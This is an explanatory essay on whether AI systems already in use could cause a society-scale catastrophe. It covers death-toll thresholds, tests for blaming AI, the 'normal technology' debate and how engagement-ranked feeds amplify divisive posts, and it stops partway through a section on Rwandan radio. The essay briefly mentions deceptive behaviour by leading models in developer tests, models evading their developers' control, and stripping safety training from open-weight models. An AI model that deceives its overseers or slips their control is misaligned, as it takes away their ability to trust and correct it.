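# Could AI Already in Use Cause a Society-Scale Catastrophe?

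## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already rank the posts people read, answer their questions, write software, recognise faces for the police and suggest targets to armies. Research on the dangers of AI has mostly focused on two extremes of harm. Researchers in AI ethics study how states and companies use present systems to treat individuals unfairly, often along existing lines of discrimination. Researchers in AI safety have worried most about future systems, more capable than people, that might cause human extinction. In *Better without AI* (2023), David Chapman, who holds a doctorate in AI, argues that both fields have neglected the wide range of disasters in between. He calls these disasters "moderate apocalypses" and puts their upper limit at the worst wars and oppressions in history.

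The book's boldest claim is that AI as it stood in 2023 was already "potentially apocalyptic", in Chapman's words, even with no further technical development. For example, machine-written content could push political factions into war. If the claim is right, halting work on stronger models would not remove the danger, and neither would laws that cover only future models. But testing the claim requires specifying how severe the harm must be, which systems count, and how to decide whether AI caused an outcome.

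### How much harm

Past disasters show roughly how large a society-scale catastrophe is. Their death tolls are uncertain because governments destroyed or falsified records, and historians still disagree over how many deaths from hunger and disease to count.

| Disaster | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| First World War, 1914–18 | 15–22 million |
| Second World War, 1939–45 | 50–85 million |
| Great Leap Forward famine in China, about 1959–61 | 15–55 million |
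| Stalin's Great Terror, 1937–38 | 0.7–1.2 million |
| Cambodian genocide, 1975–79 | 1.5–2 million |

The Centre européen Robert Schuman counts 9.7 million military deaths and about 10 million civilian deaths in the First World War. For the Second, the National WWII Museum in New Orleans gives 15 million battle deaths and 45 million civilian deaths. Higher totals for that war come largely from higher estimates for China. The death toll of China's famine is the most disputed. The journalist Yang Jisheng estimates 36 million deaths in *Tombstone*, and the historian Frank Dikötter estimates at least 45 million in *Mao's Great Famine*. The Soviet secret police recorded 681,692 executions in 1937 and 1938. Michael Ellman, an economist who worked through the archival figures, added deaths in custody and put the total at 950,000 to 1.2 million. In Cambodia, the historian Ben Kiernan estimates that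 1.67 to 1.87 million people died, more than a fifth of the country's population.

A society-scale catastrophe kills millions of people or takes away their freedom, but falls short of human extinction. The five disasters used here for comparison all took many months or years, and needed a great many people to keep carrying out decisions.

Counting only deaths leaves out much of what a totalitarian regime does. About 18 million people passed through the Soviet labour camps and colonies between 1930 and 1953, and the archives record roughly 1.6 million deaths there, so a death count omits more than nine in ten prisoners. East Germany killed far fewer people (at least 140 died at the Berlin Wall), but it kept some 16 million under one-party rule for four decades.

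Harm of that kind is hard to measure. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, separate tangible harm, such as injury or lost money, which an outsider can verify, from intangible harm, which nobody can observe directly and reasonable people disagree about. Converting lost freedom in East Germany into an equivalent number of deaths, for example, requires a judgment about how much worse a year under the regime was than a free one, and the historical record does not settle that. The country's 16 million people lived 640 million person-years over 40 years. If each death takes away 40 years of life, the total loss equals 160,000 deaths if a year under the regime was 1 percent worse, and 1.6 million if it was 10 percent worse.

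The same problem appears in a survey of 272 AI experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) placed more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, and global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in" at the same top level of severity. They concede in a footnote that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths, which would make the scale wrong by a factor of 100.

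It is safer to keep the two counts separate. Loss of freedom can be measured by how many people lost it, for how long, and which freedoms they lost: to speak, to organise, to leave, to remove a government, or to live without fear of arbitrary arrest. A regime that takes most of these from millions of people for years meets the standard even if it kills few of them. A regime that could never end would exceed the standard. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk, which covers threats to humanity's long-term potential and so includes an inescapable dictatorship as well as extinction. An existential catastrophe in that sense is different from the disasters in the table, and larger.

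### Lower and higher bars

Lawmakers use the word "catastrophic" for much smaller events. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in the AI-law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act originally set it at 100 or more people, but an amendment changed this to more than 50, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper says that he and his co-authors borrowed the number from legislation to define a major AI-enabled terrorist attack in their research.

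Fifty casualties and a million deaths differ by a factor of at least 20,000. An event could therefore be the worst AI disaster on record, and meet the legal definition of a catastrophe, and still be far below the scale of Chapman's claim.

The California definition also counts only harm from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. It excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Those limits make sense for a statute that defines what companies must report, but they would leave out most of the history in the table, because famine and terror came from long campaigns that states ran under their own laws.

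The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and separately about the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The second threshold is over 800 million deaths, roughly ten times the highest estimate for the Second World War. A society-scale catastrophe falls in the wide range between these thresholds, so a forecast for either one provides little direct information about its likelihood.

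A disaster can pass a threshold of $100 billion in damage without resembling a world war. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. Financial loss matters at society scale when it leads to hunger, the collapse of public order or war.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines an "AI disaster" without a numerical threshold. Its definition, which the British trade association techUK reproduces, is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. This takes account of resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and recover, which a death threshold does not measure. But the definition also allows a disaster to be "immediate and localised", so an incident confined to a single town could qualify.

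### Existing systems, with their abilities held fixed

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen take their definition of "near-term AI" from Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk. Baum defines it as AI that already exists or that developers are actively building with a clear path to deployment. His "long-term AI" has at least human-level general intelligence, and "mid-term AI" falls loosely between the two.

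The first of those definitions changes over time. The systems that counted as near-term when Chapman wrote in 2023 are much weaker than those people use now, so an argument about existing systems needs a date. Here, existing AI means systems released or in use by December 2026. This is slightly narrower than Baum's category because it excludes models that a company is still testing and has neither released nor put to use. It still covers a broad group, including social media feeds built on engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely users are to click, reply, share or keep watching. It also includes chatbots, surveillance and military systems, and agents, which carry out many steps by themselves with software tools.

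"No new breakthrough" adds the assumption that models stop getting more capable. This separates arguments about existing models from arguments about future ones, which are easy to confuse. If a route to disaster requires a better model than anyone has, it may be a good reason to worry about the future, but it does not support Chapman's claim. The assumption would be a poor forecast, because companies keep releasing stronger models.

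Even if AI's abilities stay fixed, much else can change, including the number of users, which has been growing fast. OpenAI, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, while ChatGPT had 100 million in 2023. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year before, according to PPC Land's report on the company's results.

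About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Gallup, in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), found that 53 percent of US employees use it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily. The roughly three-quarters of businesses that don't use AI could still adopt the systems of December 2026 unchanged, so a safe record so far reflects only partial use.

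The price of using AI can also fall. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. This is close to the right measure for the frozen case because it holds performance constant. The trend would probably slow in a real freeze, since part of the saving comes from newly trained models that match older ones with less computing. Cheaper use also allows more copies. Whoever has the chips can run the same model thousands of times at once, so budget becomes the main limit on tasks that were once too tedious to attempt, such as reading every message in a country.

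The other changes happen around the model. A chatbot that can only write text becomes a different hazard when its operator connects it to a bank account, a power company's controls or a laboratory's ordering system. The authority a system has matters separately from its access. An official may read a computer's risk score and then decide, or the office may let the same software stop a payment or order an arrest by itself. People also take time to learn what a tool can do for them, whether they are criminals, soldiers or civil servants, so the most harmful use of a system may come years after its release.

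Some cases sit on the border of the condition:

- Stripping the safety training from an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision, is no breakthrough. The ability was already in the model.
- Better instructions, or software that divides a job among many copies and checks their work, can raise results considerably. A skilled user could have had those results in December 2026, so they belong under skill.
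- Training a face recognition system on another country's population by known methods counts as wider deployment.
- A new model that does what no existing system can do is a breakthrough, even if its makers had no new idea and merely spent more on computing.
- The same goes for a biological model that gains a new ability from fresh laboratory data, and for a more capable successor that an AI system designs.

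The condition depends on whether the ability existed at the cut-off date. This is hard to judge in practice, because nobody knows everything that existing models can do. The condition holds if someone discovers in 2028 that a 2026 model could always have planned a certain attack, but not if the model needed a few months of extra training to learn how. An outside observer might not be able to tell these cases apart.

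### Main cause, amplifier or trigger

AI could contribute to a catastrophe in different ways, and the evidence needed differs for each.

AI is the main cause of a disaster when it contributes something without which the disaster could not have happened. For example, a chatbot might guide someone with no training through making a pathogen, causing an epidemic that kills a million people. AI is an amplifier when it makes an existing danger more likely, larger or harder to survive, as when a dictatorship that already hunts dissidents uses face recognition to find many more of them with the same number of police. AI is a trigger when it sets off a conflict that other causes have made possible. During a crisis, for example, an AI warning system might report nonexistent missiles to a government that already expects an attack.

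Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen focus on how AI could amplify other dangers, making it what Ord calls a "risk factor". Their example of a risk factor is a war between great powers, which might not itself end humanity's prospects but could push governments to use or develop weapons that would. They argue that AI can likewise worsen older dangers without being anywhere near human-level intelligence. This claim is easier to defend than the claim that AI would be the main cause of a catastrophe, but it is also weaker, since nearly every widespread technology, including railways and radio, has made some danger worse.

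So the claim needs a test for attributing harm to AI, and existing tests vary in strictness. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* counts an event as an AI incident if the development or use of a system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. That suits a register of incidents, where missing a case is worse than including a doubtful one. But it would count almost any war as an AI incident, because most large institutions now use AI somewhere. Under the California law, the model must have "materially" contributed. Hoffmann and Frase set the strictest test. The AI's own behaviour must be linked to the harm, and the harm must be one that would not have occurred without it, so it is not enough for the AI to have been part of a system that caused harm.

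Their condition is a good starting point, but it should compare AI with whatever people would have used in its place, such as human informers, radio broadcasts or an ordinary search engine. The California law similarly disregards information from a model if that information is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. A catastrophe counts as caused by AI if, with those substitutes, it would not have happened or would have been smaller by a margin in the millions. If a civil war would have killed one million people without AI but killed three million with it, the extra two million deaths are themselves a society-scale harm.

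Usually nobody can know what would have happened without AI, so we have to compare probabilities. Suppose the chance of a particular war over ten years is 2 percent without AI and 3 percent with it. If the war comes, and AI only ever adds to the danger, the share of the risk attributable to AI is (3 − 2) ÷ 3, or one third. It would be wrong to say either that AI caused the war or that it had no part in it.

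Asking only whether a catastrophe would have happened without a particular trigger can make the trigger seem too important. In June 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped near the man who shot him. Without that turn the First World War might not have begun that summer, but historians don't treat the turn as the cause of the war. It also matters how soon something else would have set off the same event. A false alarm from an AI system is largely to blame if the crisis would otherwise have passed, but only slightly to blame if the two armies would have fought within the month anyway.

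AI can count as a cause of a catastrophe whether or not anyone meant harm. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe a common division of AI risks into misuse, accident and structural risk. Structural risk arises when a technology changes the conditions in which people and states act. A dictator who deliberately uses AI for surveillance is misusing it and is to blame for the result. AI is still a cause of that result if the dictator could not have kept millions of people under control with only human informers.

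## Why harm on this scale seems implausible

### How large the gap is

The number of recorded AI incidents is rising, but few of them involve many deaths. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. These totals don't measure severity, because a faked celebrity video and a fatal crash each count as one incident. Death tolls are a better basis for comparing AI incidents with past wars and regimes.

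| Case | Deaths | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over ChatGPT | about 10 | Alleged in court |
| Crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot | at least 13 | Direct, with inattentive drivers |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | 346 | Direct, but simple automation rather than AI |
| Killings of Rohingya in Myanmar, 2017 | 6,700 in a month | Facebook's feed spread hatred; its share is unknown |
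| Gaza war, from 2023 | over 70,000 | Software suggested targets; its share is unknown |
| Cambodian genocide | 1.7 million | None |
| Second World War | 60 million | None |

The ChatGPT cases include a murder-suicide in Connecticut, a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people, and the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, all reported in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026). OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death. The Autopilot figure comes from the US road safety regulator, the Myanmar figure from Médecins Sans Frontières, and the Gaza figure from the territory's health ministry.

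In the cases where software's role is clearest, the death toll is about five orders of magnitude smaller than that of the Cambodian genocide. If ten deaths a year doubled every year, the yearly total would take 17 years to pass one million. The death toll of the war in Gaza is smaller than the genocide's by a factor of about 24, but attributing every death in that war to AI would greatly overstate AI's role, since armies bombed cities for a century with targets that analysts picked by hand.

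The gap between past harms and a society-scale catastrophe looks smaller if lost freedom is counted. Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated debt notices to wrongly demand money from about 433,000 people, and the Dutch benefits affair ruined tens of thousands of families, but neither group lost its political rights. China's detention of perhaps a million people in Xinjiang was harm on a society scale. Police there used software to flag suspects, but it is unclear how many people they would have detained without it.

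The record is incomplete because the incident database depends on what journalists choose to report. Missing cases can't account for a gap of five orders of magnitude in deaths, but the gap may not last.

### Reasons to expect it to last

Existing AI systems do not pursue power over society. A feed ranks posts, a chatbot answers questions, and the company that runs them can switch them off. Developers have seen some deceptive behaviour in tests of leading models, but a machine takeover would require a system that pursued its own goals for a long time and defeated every attempt to stop it. This is a good argument against a takeover, but it does not apply to disasters in which people use whatever tools they have to gain or keep power, which are common in history.

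People and institutions also decide how AI is used. Governments pass laws, companies set budgets, and a hospital can cancel a contract. These decisions protect the public only where the public has some influence over those in charge. Under a dictatorship, the dictator controls how AI is used. The buyer of a face recognition system is usually a police force, and the people whose faces it scans have no say in the purchase.

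Past dictatorships and wars did not need AI. Stalin's police used typewriters and card files to fill their regional execution quotas, so a future tyrant could presumably do the same, and better software might add little. But AI could still make such events worse. If it made a war on the scale of the Second World War 2 percent deadlier, 1.2 million more people would die.

People have a long history of raising mistaken alarms about technology. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) recounts how some Victorian intellectuals feared that Britain would run out of coal and that industrial civilisation would end as a result. Britain still had plenty of coal underground when it closed its last coal power station in 2024. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1930 looked back on repeated fears that machines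 would destroy jobs and found that they had been wrong.

A history of mistaken alarms is a reason to demand evidence for the next one, but it overstates how safe the world was, because a warning that leads people to fix a problem looks mistaken afterwards. Programmers spent years repairing date errors before the year 2000, and little broke. People can also fail to predict the harm that does arrive. The September 2025 essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that AI had not manipulated elections as many people had predicted, while "AI psychosis", in which chatbots feed a user's delusions, took most observers by surprise.

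### AI as normal technology

That guide expands on the best-known case for expecting gradual change, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in control. They use the term to describe present AI, predict its future and recommend how to treat it.

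"AI as Normal Technology" divides technical change into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals adopt the products, and organisations and laws eventually change around them. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and most benefits and harms arrive in the later ones. Electricity did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Where mistakes have serious consequences, developers must also gather experience slowly, as with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop.

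This slowness is also a safeguard. A system must work well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones, so one that interprets instructions too literally should fail early. Operators can also restrict what a system can access, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. Companies may still cut corners to beat competitors, as steamboat, mining and meatpacking firms once did, but regulation ended those races by making firms bear the cost of accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Uber had a lax safety culture and sold its self-driving unit, Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and the more careful Waymo leads the market.

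They doubt that training models to refuse requests will do much to prevent deliberate misuse, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They would rather strengthen the defences an attacker meets later, such as email filters or screening orders for materials that could be used in a biological weapon. More generally, they recommend resilience against both accidents and attacks.

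This argument does less to rule out a society-scale catastrophe than its calm tone suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, although war is the most obvious way to kill millions of people. They accept that market forces and regulators arguably failed to correct social media, where harms are much harder to trace to a product than they are after a car crash. They also list mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and support for authoritarian rule among AI's serious risks, but classify them as "systemic", below the catastrophic level. The worst of them would be catastrophic if lost freedom counted as well as deaths, so part of the disagreement is about how to define a catastrophe.

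The claim that adoption is slow also needs qualifying. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached nearly 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that 88 percent of organisations use AI. Narayanan, in a slide talk also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, answers that such figures exaggerate dependence, because about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI but it figured in only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Both sets of numbers can be right, and which one matters depends on the harm. A hospital that tries a chatbot will not collapse when the chatbot fails, but shifting public opinion requires many users and very little of each person's working day.

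Attackers face fewer delays in using AI than organizations do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the economy but feared AI's use in cyberattacks and biological weapons. They agree that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case for safety from misuse therefore depends on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do, and on resilience. The early internet offers some support for this case. Teenagers could once bring down leading websites, but better software, rewards for reporting flaws and faster repairs made such attacks harder.

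Yet Kapoor and Narayanan also call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". They argue that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US federal government is bad at all of these. This weakens the prediction that societies will respond in time, because it depends on resilience that governments have mostly failed to build.

Adoption can be reversed, as it was when Cruise lost its licence, but some steps are hard to undo. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it. An office that has dismissed its caseworkers may need years to replace them, and a ruler who finds surveillance useful won't want to give it up.

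AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the position's theses, starting with the claim that AI will spread slowly. Much of that dispute concerns advanced AI that does not yet exist, so it has little bearing on an argument that assumes AI's abilities stay as they are today. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, challenges the prediction that AI will not meaningfully outdo trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI persuasion matters even if it is no better than a trained person's, because AI can hold millions of conversations at once.

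*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) puts more weight on disruption than earlier statements of the position did. It announces a research organisation called STABL and places STABL's outlook on a chart with two axes. One axis measures how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society, and the other measures how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects. STABL aims to score high on both. People who score high only on the first expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles, while those who score high only on the second want to protect existing professions and institutions from change.

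Kapoor and colleagues still hold that the pace of AI's effects depends more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They report a widening gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work; expert reviewers, for example, rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. But they call the present a "turbulent period", say that institutions need serious reform, and describe resilience as the most neglected defence. The institutional slowness that limits AI's spread can also delay safeguards, since a ministry that takes ten years to adopt a new tool may take just as long to write rules for it.

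The position also does not promise that existing systems will stay harmless. The 2025 guide calls AI's social effects over the next three to five years "anyone's guess", even if only current capabilities spread. That condition is very close to the assumption of no new breakthrough. The argument suggests that a sudden catastrophe from ordinary commercial use is unlikely, but it is much less reassuring about war, attackers or a government that uses AI against its own people.

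### Why disbelief comes easily

Some reasons for disbelief have more to do with how people think than with AI. One is that a disaster arising from advertising targets, official procedures and frightened generals has no villain, which makes it harder to follow than a film about a murderous robot.

Harm from a technology also attracts little notice when it is spread thinly over many people. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization. Over 15 years, that is more than the lower estimates of deaths in the First World War. Nobody planned these deaths, they happen one or two at a time, and most people see them as a consequence of having cars rather than as a catastrophe.

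People also respond weakly to the size of a number. In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000, although a life saved is worth the same in either case. These results explain weak concern better than they explain disbelief, because someone can accept a forecast of a million deaths and feel no worse about it than about a forecast of ten thousand.

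People expect tomorrow to resemble today, which can make a catastrophe hard to believe in. The sociologist Thomas Drabek interviewed 278 families who had left their homes during the Denver flood of 1965 and found that people commonly disbelieved the first warnings, whoever gave them. Researchers often call this normalcy bias. The expectation is usually right, since most days do resemble the one before. But it fails when danger builds up slowly and out of sight, because each quiet day then seems to confirm that nothing is wrong.

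People who find harm on this scale implausible may still be right, since a biased person can reach the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons anyone can check for their claim that 2027 will look much like 2025, and pointing to normalcy bias does not address those reasons.

### What Europe expected before 1914

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that even the winner of a war would lose by it, because modern wealth consisted largely of credit and trade, which a conqueror could not carry off. If a German army looted the Bank of England, for example, the panic would ruin German banks as well. Angell is often remembered as having said that a great European war could not happen, but he thought war quite possible as long as statesmen were under the illusion that it was profitable, so he campaigned to change their minds.

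In 1913 David Starr Jordan, the first president of Stanford University, wrote of the great war that always threatened Europe but never came, "Humanly speaking, it is impossible." Investors behaved as if they agreed. The historian Niall Ferguson found that bond prices barely reacted to the danger until the last days of July 1914, weeks after the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Europe had come through crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 and two Balkan wars without a general war, and each escape made the next crisis look less dangerous.

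The First World War did not surprise everyone. Before it began, the German general Friedrich von Bernhardi had published *Germany and the Next War*, and novels about invasion sold well in Britain. Still, well-informed people with money at stake did not expect it.

A dictatorship can look just as unlikely a few years before it begins. The Nazi party was still a fringe movement in May 1928, when it won 2.6 percent of the vote in Germany's election. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933.

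The fact that disaster seems implausible doesn't show that AI is dangerous. People remember 1914 because war broke out, and they forget most of the predicted disasters that never happened. The British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow said in 1960 that nuclear bombs were certain to go off within ten years, by accident or otherwise. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Neither prediction came true.

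If a catastrophe seems implausible, that is only weak evidence that it won't happen. Suppose that 70 percent of the catastrophes that happen look implausible five years earlier, and so do 90 percent of the possible catastrophes that never happen. If a given catastrophe has a 2 percent chance before we consider how plausible it looks, learning that it looks implausible lowers the chance to about 1.6 percent. The 70 and 90 percent figures are invented, but the result stays close to 2 percent whenever they are close to each other. Looking implausible is not evidence of danger either, so to judge the danger we have to examine how AI could produce the harm.

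### What a causal route must supply

A society-scale catastrophe would be five orders of magnitude larger than the clearest cases of AI causing deaths. A convincing account of how AI could cause one has to explain how a system would have enough reach, how the harm would multiply, and why correction would fail or come too late.

Reach means contact with millions of people, or control over something that millions depend on, such as food, electricity or an army's decision to fire. ChatGPT has the first kind, with 1.2 billion weekly users, but that alone isn't enough to cause a catastrophe. A million deaths among them would mean about one user in 1,200, and if a chatbot raised the death rate that sharply in a few months, doctors and statisticians would notice.

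The harm must therefore grow beyond the first mistake or crime. An infection passes from person to person, a reprisal provokes another reprisal, and a flaw in one program can affect every machine that runs it. In 1914 an assassination led to a world war because allies had promised to support each other and mobilisation plans left diplomats little time. In China's Great Leap Forward, officials exaggerated their harvests, and the state took grain from villages based on those reports. A claim that AI could cause harm on this scale needs an equally specific mechanism, with evidence that it works outside a laboratory or a thought experiment.

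The last requirement, that correction fails, is the hardest to meet because people usually act once a harm becomes obvious. Correction can fail because events move too fast, because no one can trace the damage to its source, or because the people with power to stop it benefit from it or punish anyone who reports it. In 1959 Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the Great Leap Forward, and the famine went on for two more years. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for about four years and reached hundreds of thousands of people, but the courts, press and opposition could still act, and it ended in repayments and a royal commission.

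## Feeds and chatbots that shape political conflict

Social media feeds have the reach that a society-scale catastrophe requires. More than three billion people use Facebook each month, and software ranks the political posts they see. Two chapters of Chapman's book, "Apocalypse now" and "At war with the machines", start from feeds like these.

A summary of the book's audio edition on Chartable describes the danger as "new viral ideologies, created unintentionally by recommender systems", the software that picks posts, videos or products for each user. Chapman thinks these ideologies could break societies apart. In one version of the story, parts of which are deliberately absurd, text generators tuned for engagement provoke people into political activism that ends in a world war.

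Nobody in this account has to want a war. Companies that live on advertising need attention, and political hostility is a cheap way to get it. The route has six steps, each with its own requirement:

1. Companies order feeds by predicted engagement. This requires a formula that rewards attention.
2. Hostile political posts rise to the top. They must attract more engagement than calmer or more accurate ones.
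3. People produce more of what rises. Users, politicians or text generators must respond to the reward.
4. Readers come to fear or hate the other side, more than newspapers, television and conversation would have made them.
5. Some of them take part in organised violence. They need leaders, weapons and a state that is too weak to stop them or is on their side.
6. The violence kills millions of people or ends a free government, and every attempt to stop it fails.

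The evidence is fairly good for the first three steps, mixed for the fourth and thin for the last two. A commenter in *Moderate apocalypses* (2025), a discussion of the book on the forum MetaFilter, raised the common objection that the scenario takes an "overly-online view of human behavior" and underestimates how well people adapt.

### How engagement ranking works

X (2026), the social network formerly called Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed. When a user opens the app, the software collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and adds posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. A model then predicts how likely this user is to take each of many actions on each post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

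score = sum of (weight × probability of the action)

Likes, replies and shares have positive weights. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author read the code with the help of AI, lists some of the weights: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. The weights apply to predictions about one reader, not to counts of what other readers have done, so the popular belief, drawn from these figures, that one report cancels 468 likes is a myth. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all.

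Suppose a city publishes its crime figures. One post summarises them accurately, and another blames the city's immigrants for a rise that did not happen. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights come from the blog post.

| Action | Weight | Accurate post: chance | Points | Divisive post: chance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 0.030 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 3% | 0.150 |
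| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.012 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Score | | | 0.083 | | 0.163 |

The divisive post scores almost twice as high, although fewer readers would like it and four times as many would report it. Its whole lead comes from replies. The formula counts a furious correction the same as a friendly comment, and it doesn't measure whether a post is true. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the reader doesn't follow its author, but even then the divisive post would score 0.122 and stay ahead.

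The same formula can also lower the rank of hostile posts. In this example, the divisive post would lose its lead if the predicted chance of a report rose from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 1,850. The formula and the published code therefore aren't enough to show whether hostile posts rank higher. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that X has not released its training data or the final model behind the feed.

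*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), an experiment with real users, compared tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking with the newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations. If anger followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68 percent of the tweets in the chronological feed. The ranked tweets also made readers feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own side.

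Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, but they rated the political tweets in the ranked feed lower than those in the chronological feed. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what they wanted to read about politics. This is good evidence for the second step on one platform in early 2023, although X has since replaced that ranking system. It also covers only readers' reactions to particular tweets, which may not have changed how they felt a month later.

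### What people post next

People who get a strong response to an angry post may write another. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (William Brady and colleagues, 2021) analysed 12.7 million tweets by about 7,300 users. When a user's outraged tweet got twice their normal number of likes and shares, they expressed about 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day.

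That is a small effect. Brady and colleagues did not find that the increase of 2.5 percent a day compounds. If it did, the outrage a person expresses would double in four weeks. Users also adapted to what was normal in their own network. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) note in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that the finding concerns what people wrote, not how angry they were.

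Political professionals may respond to a feed's ranking more strongly than ordinary users do. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that drew comments and reshares. Internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021 describe complaints from European political parties about the change. A Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to raise the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 percent. That is one team's estimate, but the shift it describes is exactly the third step, and parties have far more influence on a country's politics than most people who argue online.

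Feeds can also give people a false picture of their political opponents. An opinion piece in the Miami Herald argues that engagement ranking shows too many extreme voices, which leads Americans to think their fellow citizens are more hostile than they are. This matters because people may prepare for violence if they wrongly expect it from the other side. Joseph Mernyk and colleagues (2022) found that American partisans greatly overestimated how many of their opponents supported political violence. When partisans were shown the true figures, their own support for violence fell.

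### Radio in Rwanda and Facebook in Myanmar

The clearest evidence that media can increase mass killing comes from Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines. The station called for the killing of Rwanda's Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide, which killed at least half a million people. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used a natural experiment to compare villages that could receive the station with otherwise similar villages nearby where hills blocked the signal. It measured participation by how many people from each village the courts later prosecuted for taking part.

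Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the broadcasts caused about 10 percent of all participation in the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators. The estimated share was almost a third for militias and other armed groups, partly because violence spread from villages with reception to neighbouring villages without it. If deaths were proportional to participation, the broadcasts caused at least 50,000 deaths.

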